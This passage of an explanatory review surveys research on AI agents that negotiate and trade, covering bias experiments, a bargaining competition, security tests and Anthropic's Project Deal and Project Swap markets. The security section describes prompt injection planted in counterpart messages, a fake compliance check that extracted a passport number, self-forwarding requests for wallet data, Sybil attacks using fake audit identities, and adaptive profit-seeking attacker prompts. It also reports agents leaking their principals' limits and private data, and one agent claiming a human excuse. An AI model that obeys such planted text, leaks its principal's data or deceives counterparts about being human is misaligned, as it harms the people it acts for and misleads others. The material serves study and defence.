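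In a third study, four real copies of one model played together. Cooperative copies of Sonnet 4 contributed up to almost 2.5 points more when told they faced themselves. In the first study, a cooperative Sonnet 4 had tended to contribute less when told this. The larger group may explain some of the difference.

Many of the differences were statistically significant even after the rewording, so the opponent's name seems to matter. But nobody could use these results to predict whether a given agent will be more generous towards a copy of itself, because the direction of the effect depends on details of the prompt that a counterpart never sees.

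The game also differs greatly from a price negotiation. The players exchange no offers or messages, they cannot walk away, and every contribution increases the joint total, whereas a price only divides it. There is little evidence from more direct tests, such as telling a buyer's agent that the seller runs on Qwen3-Max, truthfully in half the negotiations and falsely in the rest, and comparing the prices.

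### Whether models favor their own kind

An agent might trust another AI more than it trusts a person, or trust its own model family most. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested this with factual and reasoning questions instead of bargaining. They showed 12 open-weight models the answers of seven other participants, who all gave the same wrong answer, and measured how often a model switched to it.

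Without labels, the models did so 13.3 percent of the time. The rate rose to 17.4 percent when the others were labeled as AI assistants. When they were labeled as human, it was 11.8 percent, too close to the unlabeled rate to count as a difference. A majority from the model's own family raised the rate to 16.4 percent, a statistically insignificant increase, while a majority of GPT models lowered it to 6.9 percent.

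The models reacted even more strongly to a meaningless label. When the researchers assigned each model to "Group Blue", it followed a wrong majority from Group Green only 4.2 percent of the time. This suggests the models were responding to the words "your group" more than to anything they had learned about other models.

Most of these effects disappeared when the researchers asked the models to reason step by step before answering. Current negotiating agents usually reason first, so the bias may be small in practice. An agent that skips reasoning to save time and money is more likely to show it.

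Models might also recognise and prefer their own writing without any label. Laurito and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by a model. All five chose GPT-4's descriptions 77 to 95 percent of the time, while human judges chose them 36 percent. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the data, which also covered scientific abstracts and film summaries, to see whether each model liked its own text best. The average advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The analysis would almost certainly have detected an advantage of 5 points.

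These models are old, but if the result still holds, a supplier gains by having a good model write its quotation and gains little by matching the buyer's model. The order of the two descriptions mattered far more, and it alone typically decided about 40 percent of the choices in the runs that recorded it. A firm whose agent compares two quotations should therefore have it read them in both orders.

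### People who know that they face a machine

People react to labels too. Ferraz and Houf had 1,395 participants play an auction for a prize of 100 points. Two players raised their bids in steps of 5, and both paid their final bid, but only the higher bidder won. A player who has bid 95 against an opponent's 100 loses 95 by stopping, but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning, so the bidding can climb past the value of the prize.

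Participants faced another person, an AI trained to imitate people, or an AI trained to do well against people. The instructions were always true but varied in how much they revealed. Some participants read only that they faced "an opponent", some read exactly what it was, and others read that it was one of two kinds. Because the same kind of opponent appeared under several descriptions, the researchers could estimate the effect of the opponent separately from the effect of the description.

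When the instructions said the opponent was or might be human, the median price rose by 6.7 points. When they said it was or might be an AI trained to play optimally, the price fell by 8.8. Actually facing either AI lowered the price by 9.3, so the description mattered about as much as the opponent did. The EU's AI Act entitles people to know that they are dealing with an AI system but leaves open how to describe it. In this auction, calling the opponent "an AI", with no further detail, had no detectable effect.

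In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2 or with another person. Without chat, participants cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49 percent of rounds, and a single conversation before each game raised this to 84 percent. When the two sides could chat before every round, participants cooperated at least as much with GPT-5.2 as with a person.

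Participants' strategies differed, however. With a person, the most common strategy was to copy the partner's last move, which punishes betrayal. With GPT-5.2, it was to cooperate unconditionally, which fitted 40 percent of participants, compared with 15 percent of those who had a human partner. The partners differed in behavior as well as identity, and GPT-5.2 rarely betrayed anyone first, so participants had little to punish. If people do watch a friendly AI less closely than they watch each other, an operator could profit from an agent that cooperates until the largest deal and then betrays its partner.

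Expectations also depend on the kind of machine. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) used a game in which players choose numbers and the one closest to a set fraction of the average wins. Players should choose lower numbers if they expect others to do so, and if everyone reasons perfectly, they all choose zero. People chose lower numbers against language models than against people, and those who chose zero cited the models' reasoning ability and, unexpectedly, their willingness to cooperate. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), participants who believed they faced a simple rule-based AI in a prisoner's dilemma said they would betray it early to find out how it punished betrayal. They cooperated less with it at first than with what they believed was a language model.

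### A competition against a mixed pool

An agent has reason to care what kind of counterpart it faces if different kinds bargain differently. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared people, language models and programs that used Bayes' rule by having groups of three trade colored chips, with only one kind of player in each group. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro often offered more than they asked for, and had few offers refused. The Bayesian programs asked for more than they offered and had many offers refused, but their groups gained the most.

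The GLEE Competition put such players in one pool. From August 1 to 29, 2026, entrants' agents played live against one another and against people for $6,000 in prizes. In GLEE's bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round. In its negotiation game, a seller and a buyer haggle over the price of one item. In its persuasion game, which lasts 20 rounds, the seller sees the quality of a new product each round and sends the buyer a message, and the buyer decides whether to pay a fixed price.

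Arnold (2026) reports in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* that the platform disclosed the opponent's identity in only about half of the games. The platform scored each result by comparing the payoff with what others had earned in the same role under the same settings, adjusted for the opponent's strength. A rating of 2,000 is the middle of the field, and 80 points correspond to one percentile.

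Some entrants treated people and programs differently. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) describes sudsho, a rule-based program that calls no language model during play. When splitting a sum, it offered at least 37 percent to people, 32 percent to unknown opponents and 26 percent to opponents disclosed as agents. The minimum was highest for people because they tend to refuse lopsided splits. If the same rule applied to the surplus of 30 on the machined part, the minimum offers would be 11.1, 9.6 and 7.8.

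Srivastava and Aqlan based those figures on earlier experiments with people, not on results from the competition. The higher minimum for people also cannot have made much difference. In a 45-hour test in late August, about half of sudsho's opponents were disclosed agents and the other half were hidden, so few were known to be human.

### Learning the pool instead of the opponent

sudsho relied much more on what the pool as a whole would accept. In one type of bargaining game, opponents accepted an opening offer of exactly half the sum 83 percent of the time, but an offer of 48 percent only 61 percent of the time. An agent can use that fact without knowing whom it faces.

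To find out which parts of the program mattered, Srivastava and Aqlan replayed 4,000 of its bargaining games from each of three periods with some of its rules removed. When the original opponent's recorded decisions did not show what it would have done, they used a statistical model to predict it. The last column covers only replays that did not need the model.

| Version of sudsho | Change in rating, all replays | Change in rating, fully recorded opponents |
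|---|---|---|
| Without limits based on the pool | −274 to −330 | −251 to −429 |
| Without practical safeguards | −939 to −1,130 | 0 to +43 |
| Equilibrium play only | −1,994 to −2,007 | −418 to −678 |
| Even splits only | −1,074 to −1,136 | −443 to −603 |

Playing only the equilibrium strategy did worst, losing about 25 percentiles across all replays and 5 to 8 in those with fully recorded opponents. The smaller figures are safer to rely on because, in a separate check, the replay method estimated a loss about twice as large as the one another rule change had caused in live play.

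Equilibrium play failed because the opponents did not play the equilibrium. When the number of rounds is fixed and the opponent will make the last offer, a first player who reasons backward from the end can conclude that it should ask for less than 40 percent, although much of the pool would have accepted half. What opponents accepted also depended less on their own patience than theory predicts. When sudsho's discount factor was 0.95, the typical disclosed agent accepted about 28 percent of the sum if its own factor was 0.8 and about 51 percent if it was 1. Rubinstein's formula for open-ended bargaining gives 17 and 100 percent.

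The researchers removed about a dozen practical safeguards together, including the separate minimum offers for people and agents. With fully recorded opponents, removing them made almost no difference, so there is no evidence that distinguishing people from agents improved sudsho's results.

Galat and Rizoiu (2026) assigned pricing rules at random during live play, so *How Far Can an Agent Push?* provides stronger evidence that fitting an agent to the pool of opponents can help. In the negotiation game, prices based on what recent opponents had accepted raised results by 7 percentiles over 21,168 games. Almost all of the gain came from games in which each side knew the other's value. When values were hidden, the learned prices did no better than a fixed schedule.

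Behavior in the pool also changed quickly. The same named opponents accepted near-equal splits 45 percent of the time at first and 33 percent of the time 18 hours later. Galat and Rizoiu got the best predictions from a model that halved the weight of each observation every four hours. So even an agent that knows which opponent it faces may have outdated information about that opponent.

### Modeling the individual opponent

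Other entrants tried to learn about each opponent during the game. Arnold's agent started with a list of possible discount factors and used each offer to update their probabilities. At first it updated them too quickly. One unusual demand raised its estimate of the opponent's discount factor from 0.82 to 0.92, so the agent mistook the opponent for a patient one and made a large concession. Arnold then made the agent give less weight to the first few offers.

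Arnold tested the modeling by replacing it with fixed assumptions in simulated games against 11 kinds of artificial opponent. The average score barely changed in bargaining, from 0.238 to 0.234, or in negotiation, from −0.251 to −0.262. In persuasion it rose from 0.269 to 0.312, so the modeling had hurt somewhat there. Arnold defends the modeling as protection against the deceptive sellers in the live pool, a benefit that the average over simulated opponents may understate.

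In *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in live play. They sorted opponents into profiles such as "competitive-hardline", and in some games let the agent also use a description of how the opponent had behaved so far. Results improved by 2.5 percentiles in bargaining and 1.9 in negotiation, but only 38 bargaining games and 100 negotiation games qualified, and both gains could easily be due to chance.

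The winning agent also used information about individual opponents. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks*, had GPT-5.5 revise the agent's rules between games, through 725 versions. The final rules classified how an opponent conceded, based on its past offers, and in negotiation they also used information about opponents from earlier games. Ordinary code made nearly all the decisions. The agent's ratings were 2,760 in bargaining, 2,762 in negotiation and 2,262 in persuasion, so even the winner averaged only around the 60th percentile in its best games. Fu and colleagues did not test how much the information about opponents contributed.

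The GLEE Competition leaderboard ranked each account by its best agent, and sudsho's account came 26th of 71. Arnold reports finishing 55th of 198 teams, evidently on a different count. In the final two days, Galat and Rizoiu's agent fell from 11th of 460 agents in bargaining to 96th of 488, although its way of playing had not changed. Small differences in rank are therefore weak evidence of which method was better.

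Many of these opponents met only once or twice, which left little time to learn about them. A full description of an opponent's method would be more useful than a few offers or a label. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), language models played strategy games against fixed programs, and frontier models exploited a program more fully when researchers added its strategy to the rulebook than when they hid it. A buyer can rarely expect a supplier to provide such a description.

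### Acting on a false identity

In GLEE the platform supplied the label, but on an open market the counterpart may supply it and may lie. Suppose that every person accepts 11.1 of the surplus of 30 but nothing less, and that every program accepts 7.8. An agent that offers everyone 11.1 always keeps 18.9. If it offers 7.8, it keeps 22.2 with a program but gets nothing with a person, so the lower offer is better on average only if the counterpart is a program more than 85 percent of the time.

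A program that passes as a person gains 3.3 in this example, so an unverified claim to be a person is weak evidence. The same program might pose as a person to an agent like sudsho but as a ruthless optimiser to a human buyer. In Ferraz and Houf's auction, people who thought they might face an optimising machine raised their bids less often when they were already ahead, and this restraint helps a rival bidder.

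An agent can also lose out when it is falsely told that its counterpart runs on the same model. With the original prompts in *The AI in the Mirror*, a selfish Qwen3 contributed 4.2 points more per round to a cooperative Llama 4 when it was told that it faced itself. Over 20 rounds, that would give Llama 4 about 67 more points if nothing else changed. But the false statement came from the system prompt, which models usually trust more than a message from the other side. Soffer and colleagues also supplied their labels themselves, so neither experiment shows that a seller's agent could get the same effect by writing "I run on Qwen too, and 92 is a fair price".

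The little evidence on claims made by the counterpart suggests that their form matters. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), counterparts that claimed authority did not, on average, make 17 models commit more breaches, such as disclosing private data. Messages containing injected instructions raised the breach rate by 16 percentage points. One such message was presented as an automated compliance check and stated that AI agents acting for customers had to confirm the account holder's passport number and home address, and Gemma-4-12B supplied both.

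An agent that cannot verify a label can still choose terms that do not depend on it. In the example, an agent that offers 11.1 to everyone gives up 3.3 in each deal with a program, while one that mistakes a person for a program loses the whole 18.9. A compromise of 9.6, in line with sudsho's minimum for unknown opponents, would be the worst choice here, because people would refuse it and programs would have accepted less. That offer makes sense only if limits vary enough within each group that some people would accept 9.6 and some programs would refuse 7.8.

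## Security tests against hostile counterparts

A seller's agent that poses as a person to get a better price is still trying to make a deal. Other counterparts try to make the buyer's agent act against its own principal. Researchers test how well agents resist this by staging attacks.

Exploitation can be hard to tell from tough bargaining. If the machined part is worth 100 to the buyer, a seller that bluffs about its costs and holds out for 98 is bargaining hard, because the buyer still gains 2 and is free to refuse. A seller that gets the agent to pay 105 has exploited it, because the buyer would have done better with no deal. A seller can also exploit the agent at a price of 98, for example by planting an instruction in a message to learn the buyer's limit before setting the price. Some of the tests below miss cases like this one because they count only deals that lose money, which software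 can check for.

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in trade between AI agents, divides the threats into five groups: corrupted reasoning, unauthorised payments, misplaced trust between agents, market manipulation and breaches of regulation. It argues that an attack usually starts in one group and does its damage in another. For example, a sentence in a supplier's message can corrupt the buyer's reasoning, causing a payment that nobody can reverse. A counterpart can start such an attack with a hidden order to deceive, a message that acts as an instruction, a question designed to reveal a limit, or several false identities.

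### Hidden orders to deceive

An operator can tell an agent to cheat, and the other side sees only the resulting messages. *BazaarBench* (2026) reproduces this in a simulated market where agents trade with each other on behalf of individuals. Some agents get hidden instructions to list goods they don't own, overstate an item's condition, close a sale without evidence of an exchange or ask for personal data. Their prompts also keep the ordinary rules, which a dishonest operator would delete, so the test may understate how far a deceptive agent would go.

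A fixed list also covers only the tricks that researchers have thought of. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) instead searched for the prompts that earned the attacking agent the most profit. They started with a few prompts, generated variations, played each one against the target several times, kept the most profitable, and repeated the process, all without telling the attacker to deceive.

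In one of the four games, two agents divided 100 and each had costs of 30, so an even split would give each a gain of 20. An agent lost money if it accepted less than 30, but the agents lost nothing if they failed to agree. The table gives average gains over 20 games.

| Target model | Attacker before the search | Attacker after the search | Target after the search | Target with defensive rules |
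|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

Before the search, the attacker earned about half of the available 40 against every model. Afterwards, it earned more than 40 against five of the six, which is possible only if the target accepts a loss. GPT-5.2 refused more often than the others. In its games, the two sides' average earnings add up to 26 instead of 40, which implies that it made a deal in only 13 of the 20 games. However, it lost about 20 in each of those deals.

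The successful prompts relied mainly on urgency, invented rules and plausible-sounding constraints, and only occasionally on prompt injection. Wang and colleagues count any tactic that reliably costs the target money as an attack, so a tough but honest negotiator might also have earned some of the attacker's extra profit. Deals that leave the target worse off than refusing are easier to interpret, because no legitimate argument should persuade an agent to accept one.

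The search also needs many games against a target that doesn't change. A supplier might play them against a buyer whose agent negotiates thousands of small contracts, or against its own copy of the buyer's model. In a single sale to a stranger, it would have to rely on tactics that work against most agents.

As a defence, the researchers took the games with the worst losses, had the target model summarise its mistakes as short rules, and added the rules to its prompt. All six models then made a profit against the same attacker, though less than half of what an even split would have given them. Preliminary results suggest that most of the improved agents also withstood a newly optimised attacker, while a minority needed more rounds of the same process.

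Training is another possible defence. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a buyer built on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested against sellers that begged for a better price. It scored 0.70 on the researchers' measure of economic results, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.4. Training also reduced how often it went over budget, from 7.8 to 0.2 percent of cases. But it reached a deal in only 77 percent of negotiations, fewer than some of the other leading models. Begging is ordinary emotional pressure, so the result may not carry over to fraud.

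### Odd claims that succeeded where pressure failed

People design most security tests, and they naturally try tactics that might fool a person. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a 2026 Microsoft Research study by Huang, Payne and colleagues, looked for tactics that would not fool a person. The researchers had a language model turn each of 2,500 Wikipedia articles, on subjects from game theory to Soviet history, into about 12 bargaining strategies. Many of the 30,000 strategies were absurd. Some involved citing treaties that don't exist, and others involved blaming a low offer on an invented mathematical limit in the buyer's payment software.

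A buyer running on GPT-5 used these strategies to buy coffee beans worth 4 dollars each to the seller and 8 to the buyer. The two sides had five turns, and the seller made a loss if it accepted less than 4. In 1,000 negotiations between two copies of GPT-5 without the strategies, neither side made a loss. When the buyer used them, the seller lost money in 0.5 percent of negotiations when it ran on GPT-5, 0.2 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17.1 percent on the small Qwen3-4B.

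The sellers kept to their price against familiar tactics such as extreme opening offers, staged concessions and appeals to authority, and sometimes identified the tactic in their reasoning. Huang and colleagues think that training data contain many examples of ordinary pressure but very few of strange stories such as a fictitious coffee treaty, so a model trained to be helpful engages with the story instead of dismissing it. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by training a model on some odd strategies and testing it on others. They also give no separate loss rate for ordinary pressure, so it is unclear how much the strangeness of a story adds to the losses.

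The loss rate of 1 in 200 is an average over thousands of strategies, most of which presumably never worked. This may explain why it is so low when the researchers say the strategies "consistently compromised even frontier models". A real attacker would reuse the few that worked, as the profit search does. The rate also excludes sellers who were talked into a poor price above 4 dollars. The researchers left defences to later work, but they doubt that rules in a system prompt will be enough, because whoever writes the rules has to anticipate the attack.

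### Messages that act as instructions

Prompt injection makes an agent's model treat part of a message as an order, so the attacker doesn't need to persuade anyone. The entry that used it in the MIT competition, "Inject+Voss", first planted commands that made opposing agents reveal their positions and the offers they might make. Whenever an opponent then proposed something worse, it replied with a question recommended by the negotiation writer Chris Voss, which asks how one could possibly accept such terms. In an early draft of their paper, Vaccaro and colleagues report that Inject+Voss claimed more value than any other entry. But its opponents' ratings put it in the bottom 4 percent, which badly lowered its overall rank because the ranking combined both measures.

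The first step has no human equivalent. People can be tricked into revealing a limit, but they know when a request comes from the other side and, as Walsh notes, would probably recognise this one as inappropriate. A language model may comply even if the request gives no reason. The overall winner, which hid its preparation from opponents, ranked in the 93rd percentile for claiming value, but nobody tested it without that safeguard. The person who wrote Inject+Voss worked for a company that provides AI negotiation to large corporations, so people in the industry evidently know how to use injection, though this doesn't show that the company does so.

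*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), an earlier simulated market from Microsoft, compared injection with other kinds of manipulation. Customers' agents search for a restaurant or a contractor, question the businesses' agents and pay one of them. The researchers added manipulative text to some businesses' descriptions: false awards, false reviews, alarming claims about competitors, or injected instructions in a milder and a stronger form. Injection often redirected every payment to the manipulator when the customers' agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b or Qwen3-4B. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all the kinds of manipulation tested.

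Some newer models resist less well. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), which introduced SovereignNegotiation-Bench, tested 17 open-weight models released in 2025 and 2026. The injected text either asked for identity data or told the agent to accept an offer that needed its principal's approval. Compliance ranged from 5 percent of cases for Gemma-4-E2B to 57 percent for Qwen3.5-9B.

Larger models weren't reliably safer. Gemma-4-31B complied in 31 percent of cases, six times as often as the much smaller E2B. But E2B's low rate probably doesn't reflect caution, because it reached the right outcome without breaching a duty in only 25 percent of all negotiations, compared with 71 percent for the 31B model. Liu ran the models with reasoning switched off or set low, so agents that use more reasoning may do better.

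An injected instruction can also arrive from a counterpart the agent knows and trusts. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models, could message each other, trade and send money. In one attack, the attacker sent an agent a message that asked for private wallet data and told it to forward the request. All six agents in the test group complied. The message circulated for over twelve minutes, and the victims' principals paid for the more than 100 model calls it used. Huang and colleagues later wrote that such messages had spread through more than 100 agents, but the original report describes only these six.

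One proposed safeguard is to have several copies of a model check each decision. Mao and colleagues point out that this fails if all the copies share the same weakness.

### Questions designed to reveal a limit

In the consumer-purchase experiments, many buyer agents revealed their budget when a seller asked. A hostile counterpart can also give a pretext for asking, such as a security check, and fully exploit the answer. Liu's simulated counterpart does both. Once an agent reveals the worst terms its principal would accept, the counterpart offers those terms and never improves on them. If the agent instead reveals a weakness, such as a deadline, the counterpart gives up at most half of the surplus.

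A careful rule-based agent earned 70 percent of the best gain a faithful agent could reach. When Liu added one sentence stating the agent's limit and changed nothing else, it earned nothing. In a similar test with Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B, the added sentence reduced the share of that gain earned by 30 and 32 percentage points, counting only negotiations that ended in a deal both with and without it.

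These are worst-case prices, because current language models often fail to exploit a limit they know, as the trades in rice and soap showed. But an operator can fix that weakness with a few lines of ordinary code. Code that compares each message with a list of phrases and then holds the price would behave much like Liu's counterpart.

Agents gave the requested information in 2 to 56 percent of the cases where the counterpart tried to extract something. Yet they disclosed their limit only 1 percentage point more often in these cases than with a cooperative counterpart, partly because many of these attempts asked for something else, such as an identity number. The larger problem is that agents volunteer their limits. Nemotron-3.5-30B did so in 80 percent of all negotiations. Even Gemma-4-26B, the best model overall, once told an internet provider that its client wanted 165 dollars but would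 take 145, and got 145. Sixteen of the 17 models revealed their limit more often than they agreed to terms beyond it.

Liu tried three defences on Qwen3.5-9B. A checklist of duties in the prompt made no clear difference. A stricter prompt from another benchmark reduced breaches, but it also cut the share of negotiations ending in a deal from 59 to 26 percent. Software that blocked unauthorised commitments stopped nearly all of them but didn't reduce disclosure, because it didn't check the messages. A filter that did check them could still miss a limit that the agent reveals through its offers, for example by conceding less and less as it approaches that limit.

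### One controller behind several names

An agent that distrusts a claim can ask others to confirm it, but this helps only if the others are independent. In a Sybil attack, one party creates several identities that appear independent. Microsoft Research tried this on its platform with three agents that had official-sounding names. Each contacted the victim about the same invented audit, in different words, and said the other two could confirm it.

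Many agents complied. One received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with summaries of its private conversations with five other agents. Another added the attacker's text to its own system prompt, which could also affect its later conversations. Some refused, and one said that "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft Research gives no success rate, so the test shows that the attack can work but not how often.

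Reputation systems have the same weakness. In another test on the platform, the attacker induced one agent to post a false accusation against another and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented further evidence. Nothing connected the post to the attacker. A seller could use the same method against a competitor.

*Agent Bazaar* (2026) studies a single language-model agent that runs several seller accounts and describes equivalent fraudulent goods in different words for each. A buyer that only looks for copied text would miss the link between the accounts. The project trains agents to prevent such fraud.

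Some buyers' agents barely compare sellers. In Magentic Marketplace, customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted all the planted text, always chose the first proposal in some conditions. The wholesaler behind the three quotations might therefore do just as well with one company that answers quickly.

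The most developed defence limits how much trust false identities can gain from one another. In *AgentValve* (2026), each agent sets a maximum amount of trust for every agent it knows, and trust in a stranger has to pass along these links. If honest firms' links to a fraudster's network add up to 5,000 dollars, a buyer outside the network will authorise at most 5,000 dollars in payments to it, however many companies the fraudster runs. The fraudster can raise this limit only by winning more trust from honest firms. Attackers can also harm honest sellers by routing payments through honest agents and then leaving bad feedback, which uses up trust that genuine payments need.

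In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on records of 66 million real payments by agents. The method rates a service provider by the chains of past payments that connect it to a network the buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks on the ratings seen by 813 buyers, manipulation cost 20 percent of everything those buyers had spent, and was about 23 times harder than with a standard method based on similarities between buyers. But the payments averaged only about 9 cents, so an attack could cost little compared with the profit from one large industrial contract.

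Neither method would necessarily expose the wholesaler. If its three companies have all delivered good parts for years, they deserve their ratings even though they only pretend to compete with each other.

### Newer models and losses in real trade

Leading models now resist familiar attacks much better than GPT-4o did, but that doesn't show that they can resist an attacker that adapts. GPT-5.2 lost heavily to one, even though it came out after Sonnet 4.5. A fair comparison of those two models would run the same adaptive search against both. The results above don't cover the GPT-6 models or Claude Opus 5.5, so they don't show whether the current generation would resist such a search.

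Almost all of these losses happened in simulations or on test platforms. Huang and colleagues mention one real case, reported by the Wall Street Journal, in which journalists used false business reasons and fabricated documents to get free snacks and loss-making deals from an AI running a vending machine. The attackers in that case were people rather than AI agents, and the sums were small.

The survey by Mao and colleagues doesn't fill this gap. It describes 12 routes from an initial weakness to financial harm. It cites two works as direct evidence that attackers can exploit agents' biases in negotiation, and one as direct evidence of market manipulation through false identities. The survey counts laboratory demonstrations as well as confirmed incidents as direct evidence. It also cites an unaudited figure of over 3 million dollars for trades between agents without escrow or verification,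 but this is the value of the trades, not the amount stolen.

Few losses have been documented, but more may have occurred. Mao and colleagues expect the most damaging attacks to build up from small ones that each look plausible. For example, if a supplier learns how to get a buyer's agent to pay 2 more per part, the buyer loses 20,000 over 10,000 parts, even though every invoice shows a price below the buyer's limit.

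## Markets in which agents traded for real people and firms

Nearly all the prices so far come from negotiations over goods that nobody owned. In December 2025, 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office spent a week selling their belongings to one another through AI agents. They then met to hand over the goods, including a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the market and an experiment that the participants didn't know about, in which some people's agents ran on a weaker model than others'.

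### A market run four times

Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic used the answers to write the agent's system prompt. It also gave each participant a $100 budget, paid out afterwards as a gift card and adjusted for what the agent had earned and spent.

The agents traded on Slack, a workplace chat program. Software gave them turns in random order, and on its turn each could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. They wrote in ordinary English, with no set procedure, and couldn't consult their principals.

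Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants could watch one market of each kind, but they didn't know how the two differed or which of the four would count. In the market that counted, which was all-Opus, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

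One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, excused a late reply by saying it had been busy moving house. Anthropic suspects that Claude had started playing the role of a person chatting online. Everyone in this market knew that agents were doing the trading, but on an open market a counterpart could easily have thought a human wrote that message.

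### What the weaker model cost

Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, once with Opus as the seller's agent and once with Haiku. Opus got $3.64 more per item on average. It sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid the price up. Haiku asked $40 for the ruby and sold it for $35.

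This comparison ignores the buyer's model, so Anthropic also fitted a regression to all 782 deals in the four markets. In outline, the formula is

*price* = *item* + *market* + *s* × (seller has Opus) + *b* × (buyer has Opus),

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The *item* term gives every item its own baseline, so the regression compares the bike only with the same bike in another market. The *market* term absorbs general differences between the four markets. An item that sold only once has nothing to be compared with, so the estimates rest on the 161 items that sold at least twice. The all-Opus markets contain no Haiku agents to compare with, but they make the baselines more precise.

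The estimate was +$2.68 for *s* and −$2.45 for *b*. An item that would sell for $20 between two Haiku agents would sell for $22.68 if only the seller had Opus, and for $17.55 if only the buyer did. If both had it, the two advantages would nearly cancel out and the price would be $20.23. These differences are substantial, since the average price across the markets was $20.05 and the median was $12.

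These estimates are also uncertain. The published p-values imply plausible ranges of about 30 cents to $5 for the seller's advantage and about 50 cents to $4.40 for the buyer's. Anthropic assigned the models at random but could not do the same for the deals. If Opus agents were better at finding the keenest buyers, some of their advantage came from searching rather than haggling, as may have happened with the ruby. A buyer already negotiating with an unknown agent can lose only from the haggling, so these figures may overstate that buyer's risk.

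The regression's $2.45 is a better estimate of the buyer's model's effect on price than the $5.55 difference in raw averages. Opus sellers averaged $24.18 when the buyer had Haiku and $18.63 when the buyer had Opus, but those averages cover whatever sold in each pairing, so part of the difference probably comes from the goods.

Anthropic estimated that Opus also closed about two more deals per person, based on a comparison of the same people across the two mixed markets. An item was 7 percentage points more likely to sell with Opus, though this result fell just short of statistical significance.

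In the market whose deals counted, the average participant sold 2.7 items and bought 2.7. At that rate, the estimated price differences would cost someone represented by Haiku about $14 on a $100 budget, not counting the deals Haiku failed to make.

### Losses that people didn't notice

Before revealing which of the four markets counted, Anthropic showed the participants their results from all of them and asked for their opinions. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants were more satisfied with Opus's deals by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

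Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this, but another part of the survey is less clear. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and ranked everything they had bought and sold in each. Seventeen preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so some participants may well have noticed.

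Unsurprisingly, the fairness ratings didn't reflect the loss. Both $38 and $65 can seem a fair price for a broken bike, and an owner who would have taken $30 comes out ahead either way. The owner has to know what a better agent would have got to see the loss. These participants could see results from four markets when they answered, whereas a normal seller sees only one price.

Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who studied the MIT competition, sees two possible effects on inequality, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report. Capable agents could give expert bargaining to people without the time to learn it or the money to hire someone. But if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources, they could widen existing gaps in bargaining power. Wider gaps would be harder to correct if the losing side couldn't tell it was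 losing, because it would have no reason to switch to a better agent.

### A market for books

Project Swap, which Anthropic published in September 2026, was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to a trading floor to find them a better one. No money was involved. Each participant also ranked ten books so the researchers could score how well the agent had served its principal.

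Anthropic found that an agent's ranking of the books agreed with its principal's on 61 percent of pairs. With ten books, that is about 27 of 45 pairs, compared with 22 or 23 from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but the agents still had only a rough idea of what their principals wanted. That was the main reason the market fell short of the best possible result, and the quality of the trading mattered less. An agent in this position may gain more from questioning its principal for another five minutes than from researching its counterpart.

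(凤凰网 describes the ranked list as something employees gave their agents before trading began. Anthropic describes it as a way of scoring them, and the 61 percent figure makes sense only if the agents hadn't seen it.)

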